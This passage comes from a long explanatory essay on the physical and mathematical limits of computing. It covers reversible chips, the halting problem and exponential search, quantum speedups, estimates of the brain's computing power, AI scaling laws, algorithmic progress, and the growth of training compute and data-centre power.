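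The ranges for *N* and *V* are partly guesses, and the paper's figure for the Landauer limit at room temperature is actually *kT*, but this error is too small to matter in such wide ranges. The factor of 16 matters more, because halving the length of the numbers has usually doubled the speed of Nvidia's chips, not quadrupled it. The GB200 does about 7.4 trillion operations per joule on short numbers. If those are 4-bit operations, the ceiling is more than 600 times higher, so silicon may have more room to improve than the factor of 200 suggests.

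This ceiling also limits how cheap computing can become. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at $3,000. If chips were free, users would pay only for electricity, and computing would be 11 times cheaper. Reaching the efficiency ceiling would make it another 200 times cheaper, so a dollar could buy at most about 2,200 times as much computing as it does with an H100. Cheaper electricity would raise this figure. The estimate also excludes optical and analogue computers and any machine that recovers the energy of its switches, which could raise it too.

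### Computing without erasing

A computer that never loses information can in principle go below the Landauer limit. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed that any computation can be done without losing information. The machine keeps a record of its steps, copies the answer and then, as Works in Progress describes it, runs the process backwards. It finishes in its starting state, with the copied answer as the only change.

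The machine needs gates whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs. One is the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs, *X*, *Y* and *Z*. The first two pass through unchanged, and *Z* flips only when *X* and *Y* are both 1. If *Z* starts at 0, the third output is *X* AND *Y*. *X* and *Y* also come out, so no information is lost, and a second Toffoli gate restores the original inputs. Combinations of these gates can perform any logical operation, but they need extra wires and leave unwanted bits that the machine must later uncompute. *RENESIS* (2026) describes a tool that converts ordinary circuits into reversible ones and compares this overhead with the energy saved in each circuit.

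Reversible logic saves little unless the electrical circuit also recovers its energy. An ordinary chip charges a wire by connecting it suddenly to the supply, which wastes ½*CV*² as heat whatever the resistance. If the supply voltage instead rises gradually over a time *t*, the loss is about

*CV*² × *RC*/*t*

where *R* is the resistance. Engineers call this adiabatic charging. Running at half the speed halves the energy of each operation and cuts the power to a quarter. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that this is where reversible computing becomes interesting. Two chips at half speed can do the work of one fast chip with half the power, if the work can be divided. The customer has to buy twice as many chips, though, and at very low speeds leakage wastes what the slower charging saves.

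Michael Frank, now at Vaire, began working on reversible computing as a student in the 1990s after realising how much energy artificial intelligence would use, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). Vaire's test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that lets energy flow back and forth. In a test in August 2025, it used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. The company had hoped for more in May, when it said early tests pointed to halving the electricity used for many computations. Kahn (2025) noted that nobody had independently verified that claim.

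The chip contains only simple circuits such as adders and shift registers. Earley told eeNews Europe that Vaire had put most of its effort into the power supply and would concentrate on the logic in a second chip. In April 2026, Peddie still described the company's silicon as proof of concept in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs another computing company, told Science News that Vaire was closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but had a challenge ahead.

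A 30 percent energy saving equals about 16 months of efficiency gains at the rate since 2000. To reach the Landauer limit, a chip like the H100 would have to recover 99.994 percent of its energy. Reversible chips could be useful well before they recover that much, perhaps first in very cold equipment, where removing heat takes a lot of energy. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) proposes converting some of the chips that control quantum computers, and predicts that the converted chips would take up more area.

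### A machine that nobody can build

Some tasks would remain impossible even for a computer with unlimited speed and energy. One is determining, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. A machine that could do this would be useful to programmers, but an argument the mathematician Alan Turing made in 1936, put in terms of modern programs, shows that nobody can build one.

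Suppose someone has written such a checker. A programmer can use it to write another program, *D*, which takes the text of any program *P* and runs the checker to predict whether *P* stops when given its own text as input. If the checker predicts that *P* stops, *D* runs forever. Otherwise, *D* stops. The programmer then runs *D* on its own text. If the checker predicts that *D* will stop, *D* runs forever, and if it predicts that *D* will run forever, *D* stops. The checker is wrong either way, so a checker that is always right cannot exist.

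The proof concerns programs with unlimited memory, but real computers have a fixed amount. A machine with *n* bits of memory has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible states. If it runs for more steps than that without new input, it must have repeated a state, and it will then repeat the same steps forever. An observer could therefore, in principle, find out whether the program will halt by waiting. But a program with just 50 bytes of memory, less than a tenth of what the UNIVAC 1107's thin-film store held, has 2<sup>400</sup> possible states, or about 2.6 × 10<sup>120</sup>. According to *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation*, Lloyd estimated that the universe could have performed at most 10<sup>120</sup> operations since it began, so in the worst case waiting is hopeless even for a program this small.

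### One more element for twice the hardware

Many practical problems grow in the same way. Suppose a planner must make *n* yes-or-no decisions, and the only known method is to try every combination. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, so each new decision doubles the work, and a machine that is twice as fast can handle one more decision in the same time. If each combination takes one operation, the largest problem a machine can finish is the base-2 logarithm of the operations it can perform:

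| Machine | Operations | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, running for a year | 1.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 37 |
| Blue Gene/L, running for a year | 8.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 72 |
| LineShine, running for a year | 6.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 85 |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter at Lloyd's rate, for a year | 3 × 10<sup>47</sup> | 157 |
| The ultimate laptop, for a year | 1.7 × 10<sup>58</sup> | 193 |
| The universe since it began | 10<sup>120</sup> | 398 |

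Eighty years of hardware progress has added 48 decisions to the size of problem a machine can handle. If the work grew only as the square of the number of decisions, the same progress would have let the machine handle problems about 20 million times as large.

In 1964 Campaigne used chess to make this point. He took 10<sup>120</sup> as the number of positions and assumed that only a millionth of them matter, which leaves 10<sup>114</sup>. A computer that examines a million positions a second would need 10<sup>108</sup> seconds, or about 3 × 10<sup>100</sup> years. Even if LineShine examined one position per operation, it would need about 10<sup>88</sup> years.

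His arithmetic is right, but 10<sup>120</sup> is the mathematician Claude Shannon's estimate of the number of possible chess games. There are only about 10<sup>44</sup> legal positions, because many games pass through the same ones. Campaigne's computer would need about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> years to examine them all, and LineShine about a trillion years. Both times are far too long, but physics does not rule out examining 10<sup>44</sup> positions. If each took a single bit erasure at the Landauer limit, the energy would equal nearly 500 years of the world's present consumption. The actual energy would be much higher, because examining a position takes many operations. Go is a better example of a game that no machine could exhaust, because its roughly 2 × 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions far outnumber the operations that have taken place in the universe.

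A problem with a huge number of possibilities may still be easy, because somebody may find a method that avoids trying them all. Mathematicians have proved that the work needed to play chess perfectly grows exponentially with the size of the board. For many scheduling and routing problems, no one has found such a proof. The best known methods for these take exponential time in the worst case, and whether much faster ones exist is the unsolved problem known as P versus NP.

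### What quantum computers change

A quantum computer stores data in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. A set of *n* qubits can be in a combination of all 2<sup>*n*</sup> patterns of zeros and ones, and an operation acts on the whole combination. But a measurement gives just one pattern, at random, so the computer can't read out every answer. A useful quantum program has to make the wrong answers cancel, as waves do, before the measurement. Researchers know how to do this very effectively for only a few kinds of problem.

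Factoring large numbers is the most famous problem that a quantum computer could speed up. In 1994 Peter Shor of Bell Labs found a method that works by detecting a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, choose 7 and divide its successive powers by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 49. Of the numbers on either side, 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50 shares the factor 5. For a number with hundreds of digits, the period is so long that no known method lets an ordinary computer find it in a reasonable time. A quantum computer can find it by making the repeating pattern reinforce itself, and the number of steps grows only as roughly the cube of the number's length. In 2020 researchers factored an 829-bit number with ordinary computers, which took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor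 core. Much internet security has relied on the difficulty of factoring 2,048-bit numbers.

For searches with no pattern to exploit, the gain is much smaller. In 1996 Lov Grover, also at Bell Labs, found a way to search *N* possibilities in about 0.8 × √*N* steps, and other researchers proved that no quantum method can do substantially better. A search over *n* yes-or-no decisions takes about 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> steps. A quantum computer can therefore handle about twice as many decisions in the same number of steps, but the work still grows exponentially. Even with this gain, Campaigne's 10<sup>114</sup> chess possibilities would take around 10<sup>43</sup> years at a million steps a second. Quantum computers cannot solve the halting problem either, because an ordinary computer can simulate them, however slowly.

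Qubits also make errors far more often than transistors do, so engineers combine many physical qubits into one error-corrected qubit. In December 2024 Google reported that its error-corrected qubits became more reliable as it used more physical qubits for each. The best one used about 100 physical qubits and had an error in about one of every 700 correction cycles. Each step up in size reduced the error rate by a factor of 2.1. At that rate, reaching one error in a trillion cycles would take 28 more steps and nearly 8,000 physical qubits for each error-corrected one. Better physical qubits or more efficient codes would reduce that number. In November 2025 the company Quantinuum announced 48 error-corrected qubits on a machine with 98 physical ones, though their protection was too weak for long calculations.

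Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that a machine with fewer than a million physical qubits could factor a 2,048-bit number in less than a week. He had estimated 20 million qubits in 2019, and better methods cut that figure by a factor of 20 in six years. By the newer estimate, the hardware at the start of 2026 was still about 10,000 times too small.

### Useful answers without a complete search

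None of these results prevents a machine from playing chess well. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. In three minutes it could examine 36 billion, a negligible share of the 10<sup>44</sup> positions. It chose each move by looking several moves ahead and estimating how good the resulting positions were. Campaigne had called it "fatuous" to say that a machine would soon be chess champion, but he was objecting to the contest rather than to the machine's ability, and pointed out that bicycles are not used in Olympic footraces.

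A perfect answer sometimes takes much less than a complete search. Checkers has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> positions, but in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta proved with about 10<sup>14</sup> calculations that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They could ignore most positions because a player who already has a good reply does not need to examine the others. In 2006 another group found a route through 85,900 points on a chip and proved that no shorter one exists. The number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits, but the researchers could rule out enormous groups of routes at once. Programs that check other programs can also prove in many cases that a program will stop, though they leave the rest undecided.

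These methods work only when the problem has some structure or users will accept an approximate answer. Neither is true of breaking a good cipher, since a key with one wrong bit usually produces nonsense. At one key per operation, LineShine would take about five trillion years to try every 128-bit key. If computers become twice as fast, adding one bit to the key makes the search take as long as before.

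## Does enough hardware make a machine capable?

Deep Blue relied on fast chips and a good method of choosing moves. Since the 1960s, researchers have disagreed about whether hardware or software limits machines more.

Campaigne and Armer thought software mattered more than speed. By the time of Campaigne's 1964 talk, programs had proved theorems, played good checkers and solved first-year calculus problems on slow computers. The hardest ability still missing was induction, which means building a general model of the world from a limited sample of events. Campaigne knew of no program that could do it and thought nobody understood how it worked. He compared the problem to flight. People had dreamed for centuries of imitating birds, but they finally flew with propellers and engines, which do not exist in nature.

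Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, compared artificial intelligence to flight, which inventors with weak engines had found extremely difficult, though "with enough power anything will fly". He estimated that computers were a million times less powerful than a human nervous system, and thought this was one reason for the disappointing progress in artificial intelligence. He argued that researchers were spending their effort looking for methods that needed little computing, often without knowing whether any existed. With more power, they could try many crude methods, compare the results and improve the ones that worked. He thought manufacturers could close the gap in a decade.

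John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI project, answered in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the power, and thought existing computers might achieve it if programmed well enough. By Moravec's estimates, human vision applies about a thousand simple operations to each image, and a PDP-10 computer needed 160 seconds for each operation on a million-point image. It could therefore process one image in 160,000 seconds, or under two days. McCarthy argued that if power were the only obstacle, Moravec should already have been able to demonstrate human-level vision, very slowly, on a single picture.

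This is a good objection to the claim that researchers already knew how to solve vision by brute force. It is weaker against Moravec's argument about experiments, because a researcher who waits two days for each result can run only about 200 trials a year. McCarthy himself allowed that the shortest path to artificial intelligence might include the millionfold increase. Moravec later replied, in *Ripples and Puddles*, to people who thought that hardware was sufficient and only concepts were missing. He found their view plausible for reasoning but "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears process megabytes of raw data every second.

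### How much computing does a brain do?

To forecast when hardware would be sufficient, Moravec needed a figure for the brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job:

- The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points in an image.
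- A program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, or 100 million for the whole image.
- The retina processes about ten images a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second.

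Moravec expected computers with this power to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. He chose that price because a machine that does no more than a person is worth building only if it costs less.

The weakest step of his calculation is the last one, which scales from the retina to the brain by volume. By his own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neurons instead gives a factor of 1,000 and a total of only a million MIPS. This is about the same as his 1976 estimate of a million computers of roughly one MIPS each.

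Moravec used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Its special chips examined chess positions as fast as an ordinary computer of 3 million MIPS would have, which is one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, so the estimate predicted a close match. But *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites a calculation that a modern chess program would have reached Kasparov's level on a 100-megahertz personal computer of 1994. That computer executed at most about 100 MIPS, a thirty-thousandth of Deep Blue's equivalent and a millionth of Moravec's figure for the brain. The amount of computing a skill requires therefore depends heavily on the program.

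The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) counted signals instead. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections between neurons) each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>, which he rounded to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second and treated as an upper estimate.

The most thorough attempt is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

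- **Mechanisms.** Estimate the work needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what it does. With 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, each receiving a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, and 1 to 100 FLOP to model each signal, the total is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.
- **Functions.** Find a part of the brain whose job a program can already do, and scale up, as Moravec did. Carlsmith gave this less weight because nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex computes or how typical the retina is.
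- **Energy limits.** The brain runs on about 20 watts. At body temperature, Landauer's limit allows it to erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot do more operations than that.
- **Communication.** Infer the brain's capacity from how much information its parts exchange. Carlsmith discussed this only briefly.

Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is necessary below 10 percent. Bostrom's figure matches the top of Carlsmith's main range, but only because their assumptions differ in ways that cancel out. Bostrom assumed at least 100 times as many signals and far less computation for each. Carlsmith also warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low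 figures. None of the methods gives the minimum a machine would need, since a program may do the same task in a different way from the brain, as the chess example shows.

### What that much hardware costs now

At the H100's price of about $30,000 and its speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the estimates for the brain come to:

| Estimate | Operations a second | H100 chips | Price of the chips |
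|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina, scaled by neurons | 10<sup>12</sup> | 0.001 | $30 |
| Carlsmith's main range, low end | 10<sup>13</sup> | 0.01 | $300 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> | 0.1 | $3,000 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 | $30,000 |
| Carlsmith's main range, high end | 10<sup>17</sup> | 100 | $3 million |
| Carlsmith, under 10 percent chance of needing more | 10<sup>21</sup> | 1 million | $30 billion |

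When Carlsmith wrote, a V100 chip did 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second and cost about $10,000, so matching his central figure would have cost $100,000. Hardware that matches even the last row now exists, since the two largest data centres average the equivalent of about a million H100s each.

Moravec's forecast about cheap machines was also fairly accurate for speed. Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card, launched at $999 in 2025, does about 56 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, just over half of his 10<sup>14</sup>, and more on shorter numbers. The forecast was far less accurate for memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes, and expected computers to keep about a megabyte of memory for every MIPS. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, less than a ten-thousandth of what that rule requires for its speed. It would take 1,250 H100s, costing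 about $37 million, to hold 100 terabytes in their memory. Cheaper memory exists, but the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synapses. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every step.

The comparison also covers only the computation needed to run a program, and training one takes far more. The network ResNet-152 uses about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to classify one image, but training it took about 10<sup>19</sup>, a billion times as much. A chip that could run a brain-like program in real time might therefore be much too slow to train it.

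The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* provides the clearest evidence that hardware is not sufficient. It has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and biologists have had a map of them since 1986. At Bostrom's upper estimate of a million operations a second for each neuron, a simulation would need about 300 million operations a second, which any laptop can provide. Yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations. The map shows which neurons connect but not how each one responds to its inputs, and researchers cannot measure that reliably.

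Some people conclude that knowledge of algorithms is now the only important limit. *Brain Efficiency Much More than You Wanted to Know* argues that about 1,000 graphics processors could already run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network, if researchers understood the rest of how the brain works. Carlsmith's central estimate of about one processor per copy supports this arithmetic. Moravec and McCarthy disagreed about whether researchers can gain that understanding without much more hardware for experiments.

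### What ten times the computing buys

Thompson and colleagues collected records of performance and computing power in five fields. In each, they fitted the relation

performance = *a* + *b* × log<sub>10</sub>(computing power)

where *b* is the improvement that goes with ten times the computing:

| Field | Improvement with ten times the computing | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% |
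| Go | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts three days ahead | a third of a degree Fahrenheit less error | 94% |
| Predicting the shapes of proteins | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| BP's exploratory drilling at sea | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

A player rated 242 points above an opponent can expect to score about 80 percent against them. Each further gain of that size takes another tenfold increase in computing, so steady progress requires exponentially growing hardware. The US weather service increased its computing power by 48 percent a year, which comes to 7.7 tenfold increases from 1972 to 2017. That should have reduced its forecast error by about 2.5 degrees, and the error fell by 2.8 degrees, from 5.8 to 3.0.

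The evidence is uneven. Only five protein programs had usable figures for computing power, and Thompson and colleagues had to drop three of the four oil companies they planned to study. The share of BP's wells that succeed cannot keep rising at the same rate for long, because it cannot exceed 100 percent.

A more general problem is that programmers improved their methods as hardware got faster, so part of the gain that a fitted line attributes to computing may come from software. Thompson and colleagues answer that engineers in these fields test the effect of extra computing directly. In chess, the Deep Blue team expected about 200 points from making its machine ten times as fast, somewhat less than the 242 in the historical record. But at 200 points per tenfold increase, the modern program on a 1994 computer made up for a hardware disadvantage worth about 900 points, which is hard to reconcile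 with a small role for software. Hardware also contributed indirectly to the software's improvement, because developers tune chess programs by making different versions play huge numbers of test games on fast computers.

### Scaling laws

Language models show a similar pattern. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word in a text, or more exactly the next word or piece of a word. Researchers measure its error, called the loss, as the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computation for training. A common form of this scaling law is

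loss = *E* + *AC*<sup>−α</sup>

where *C* is the number of FLOP used in training, *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes, because text is never completely predictable, and *A* and α are constants that researchers measure. If α is 0.15, which is close to what later work by DeepMind implies, ten times the computing removes about 30 percent of the loss above *E*, and halving it takes 100 times the computing.

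Developers must also decide how to divide computing between a larger network and more text. Kaplan's group recommended increasing the size of the network faster than the amount of text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow in equal proportion, and showed it with a model called Chinchilla. Their result changed how developers used the same hardware.

More recent work supports the general relation but suggests that its constants depend on the network's design. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained networks of two designs at many sizes. The loss followed a power law for both designs but fell faster for one. Their networks had at most 29 million adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards, so the experiment cannot show whether the curves continue at the largest scales.

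A low loss also doesn't say which tasks a model can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, approached that question by combining 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

score = σ(*s*(*m* − *d*))

where *m* is the capability of the model, *d* the difficulty of the benchmark, *s* a constant for each benchmark and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the difficulty. Fitting all the scores together puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test.

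On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the computing used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. Together, these rates imply a gain of roughly 0.9 units for every tenfold increase in computing, slightly less than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. As in chess and weather forecasting, steady gains accompanied exponential growth in computing. Epoch AI's public index, which uses the same method, was still rising at about the same pace in September 2026. But the 0.9 units also include the effect of improvements in algorithms over the same period, so computing alone would have produced a smaller gain.

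### How fast do algorithms improve?

Algorithmic progress means better methods that let developers reach the same result with less computation. For image recognition, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. Ho and colleagues' later benchmark study found a gain of about six times a year, with a very wide range. In December 2025 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, put the figure between 16 and 60 times a year.

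If the computing needed for a given result falls threefold each year, it falls 27-fold over three years. At sixfold a year the reduction is 216-fold, and at 60-fold a year it is 216,000-fold. The estimates differ partly because the 2024 one used the loss on text, while the later ones used benchmark scores, which also improve when developers use better training data or add further training for particular tasks. A small new model can also learn from text that a larger model has written. If researchers count only the small model's own training, they overstate its efficiency.

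The estimates are also uncertain because newer models usually have both better algorithms and more computing, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill (2025) that correcting for this might reduce the estimated gain from 2012 to 2023, originally 22,000-fold, by a factor of about ten. The yearly gain would then fall from 2.5-fold to about twofold.

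Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern network, replaced its improved parts with older ones, and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same loss. Together, all the changes they tested reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten. Combining several improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. The total stayed below 100-fold even when they added improvements that only other researchers had measured.

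Most of the missing gain appeared when the researchers varied the amount of computing. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time and carry forward a summary of what came before. The transformer, which replaced them, compares each word directly with the earlier ones. It can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics processors. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the largest computing budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

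At 2023 budgets, the extrapolated gain from all the improvements included was 3,360-fold. The transformer contributed a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla rule another 3.7, together 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. A researcher with a small computer would have gained much less from the same discoveries. This conclusion depends on extrapolating results from tiny networks over many powers of ten, but it explains why small experiments could not reproduce the 22,000-fold figure.

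*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares two simple models of how capability depends on algorithms and hardware. In the usual model, capability equals *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the amount of computing used for training, so better algorithms always help. In an extreme alternative, capability equals *A* × *T* only until *A* reaches *T*, and then stays at *T*<sup>2</sup>. If *T* is 100 in this second model, improving *A* from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten, but improving it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing without more hardware.

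The paper gives another explanation for the evidence. Researchers may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more computing power every year. If hardware stopped growing, they might look for methods that work better at a fixed size, and might find them.

### From sufficient hardware to working machines

The decades after 1960 tested whether capable machines appear once the hardware exists. Good's guess of 1978 was wrong, and by 1970 he had moved the date to around 1994, give or take ten years. Muehlhauser describes a 1972 survey of when 67 British and American computer scientists expected machines with adult human intelligence. Within 20 years was the answer of 27 percent, while 32 percent said 20 to 50 years and 42 percent said later. Nobody had built such a machine by 2022.

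Moravec argued that these failures were not evidence against the importance of hardware, because AI researchers had hardly benefited from faster computers. Computers became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. Laboratories had bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones, going from machines that cost millions of dollars in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the mid-1980s. Chess programmers were an exception. Computer companies lent them their best machines, and chess programs improved steadily.

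This explains why AI programs had little computing power, but Moravec's earlier forecast shows that power was not enough. In 1976 he considered a million MIPS, or 10<sup>12</sup> instructions a second, sufficient. The fastest supercomputer reached that speed in about 1997, two decades after the forecast rather than one, and no machine with human intelligence followed. By then Moravec had raised his estimate of the power required a hundredfold.

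Bostrom accurately predicted that the fastest supercomputer would reach 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second between 2004 and 2008, and 10<sup>17</sup> between 2015 and 2024. Blue Gene/L passed the first mark in 2005 and Summit passed the second in 2018. His "wild guess" about software was that scientists would take fifteen years to understand the brain's basic principles well enough to start using them in computers. Developers now train nearly all large neural networks with backpropagation, which traces a network's errors back through each connection, although Bostrom wrote that it did not scale well.

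The success of backpropagation is strong evidence for Moravec's side of the argument. Researchers had the method in the 1980s, but for years they could use it only on small problems. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto used it to train AlexNet on two graphics cards that had each sold for about $500, and the network recognised photographs with far fewer errors than its competitors. They also needed more than a million labelled photographs, which earlier researchers did not have. Moravec had expected this kind of change, writing in 1998 that carefully hand-written programs gave the best results at 1 MIPS, but that at 100 MIPS learning programs could adjust the many settings better than programmers could.

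Personal computers in 1994 were already fast enough to play chess at Kasparov's level, but nobody had a good enough program. Anyone who took Deep Blue's hardware as the requirement would have thought those computers were tens of thousands of times too slow.

Progress since 2020 has depended on both hardware and software. Fugaku, which led the TOP500 list when Carlsmith published his estimates, was already faster than the top of his main range. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale can be converted approximately into the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Their formula gives about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and three hours for GPT-5 in 2025. Developers achieved that increase by using far more computing for training and by improving their methods. The trend did not jump suddenly after 2022, when the H100 became available and a single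 chip could perform the 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second that Carlsmith thought probably sufficient.

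## What will limit the machines built in the next few years?

Carlsmith's estimates suggest that one H100 may be fast enough to match a brain, but developers train models on hundreds of thousands of chips at once. The computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown much more slowly, by about 49 percent a year since 2023. Developers made up the difference by paying for more chips and longer training runs.

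### Better chips, more chips and longer runs

The number of operations in a training run is

*C* = *N* × *s* × *u* × *t*

where *N* is the number of chips, *s* the peak speed of each, *u* the share of that speed the program achieves and *t* the length of the run. In a small sample of 22 models, Epoch AI found that *u* had risen by only about 10 percent a year. Using more chips accounted for 40 to 48 percent of the growth in *C* on a logarithmic scale, which means that the number of chips in the largest runs roughly doubled every year.

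The effect of spending is easier to see in dollars. The cost of the largest runs has risen 3.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI found that their length has grown 1.4-fold a year. The value of the chips in use at any moment has therefore grown about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the gain in performance per dollar and the gain in length gives

2.5 × 1.49 × 1.4 ≈ 5.2

or slightly more than the measured growth. The close match is partly luck, because the rates come from different periods. But the formula shows how much depends on each part:

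| Scenario | Growth in one year | Growth in four years |
|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue | 5.2 times | 740 times |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.7 times | 190 times |
| Runs stop getting longer and spending grows 70 percent a year | 2.5 times | 41 times |
| Runs stop getting longer and spending stays flat | 1.5 times | 5 times |

With flat spending, developers would need four years to make the progress they have recently made in one.

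A spending freeze would slow the growth of a company's computing power more gradually if the company kept its old chips. Suppose its purchases of computing power had been growing 2.5-fold a year and its budget then stopped rising. If it never retired a chip, its total computing power would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.6-fold in the fourth. Over the four years, the total would grow eightfold, compared with 39-fold if purchases had kept growing as before.

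The 49 percent is also an average over uneven years. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Epoch AI. The 49 percent also applies to buying chips, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a graphics processor had risen about 30 percent during 2026, so renters got less computing per dollar from the same chip.

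### How long should a training run last?

A developer who has to finish by a certain date can start early and get more computing time, or start later with better chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a rate *g*, a run of length *t* is worth

*t* × e<sup>−*gt*</sup>

which is greatest when *t* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumed that chips improve 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold. Then *g* is ln 1.35 + ln 3, or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, about 8.6 months. On current trends, the longest runs would reach this limit around May 2027, though the 90 percent range extends from August 2025 to September 2029.

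*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compared this model with the lengths of real runs. The data were consistent with most versions of the limit but did not support the model's account of how developers choose a length. In a 2025 conversation, Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI gave the more practical reason that companies do not want to wait many months before starting to turn a model into a product. They thought three to six months was reasonable.

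They expected growth to slow to between 2.5- and 3-fold a year once runs stopped lengthening. That is lower than the 3.7 in the table because Epoch AI also estimates that longer runs have accounted for about a third of growth since 2018. Removing a third of fivefold growth, on a logarithmic scale, leaves 2.9-fold. Companies can delay the slowdown by moving chips from other work to training. Epoch AI thinks this could keep training runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two.

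### Electric power

In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, as the world's largest AI data centre by power, with 946 megawatts for its computing hardware. By November, a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had passed it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Cooling and other losses typically add another 20 to 40 percent at peak. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI bases many of its figures on satellite images of cooling equipment and expects about 80 percent of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

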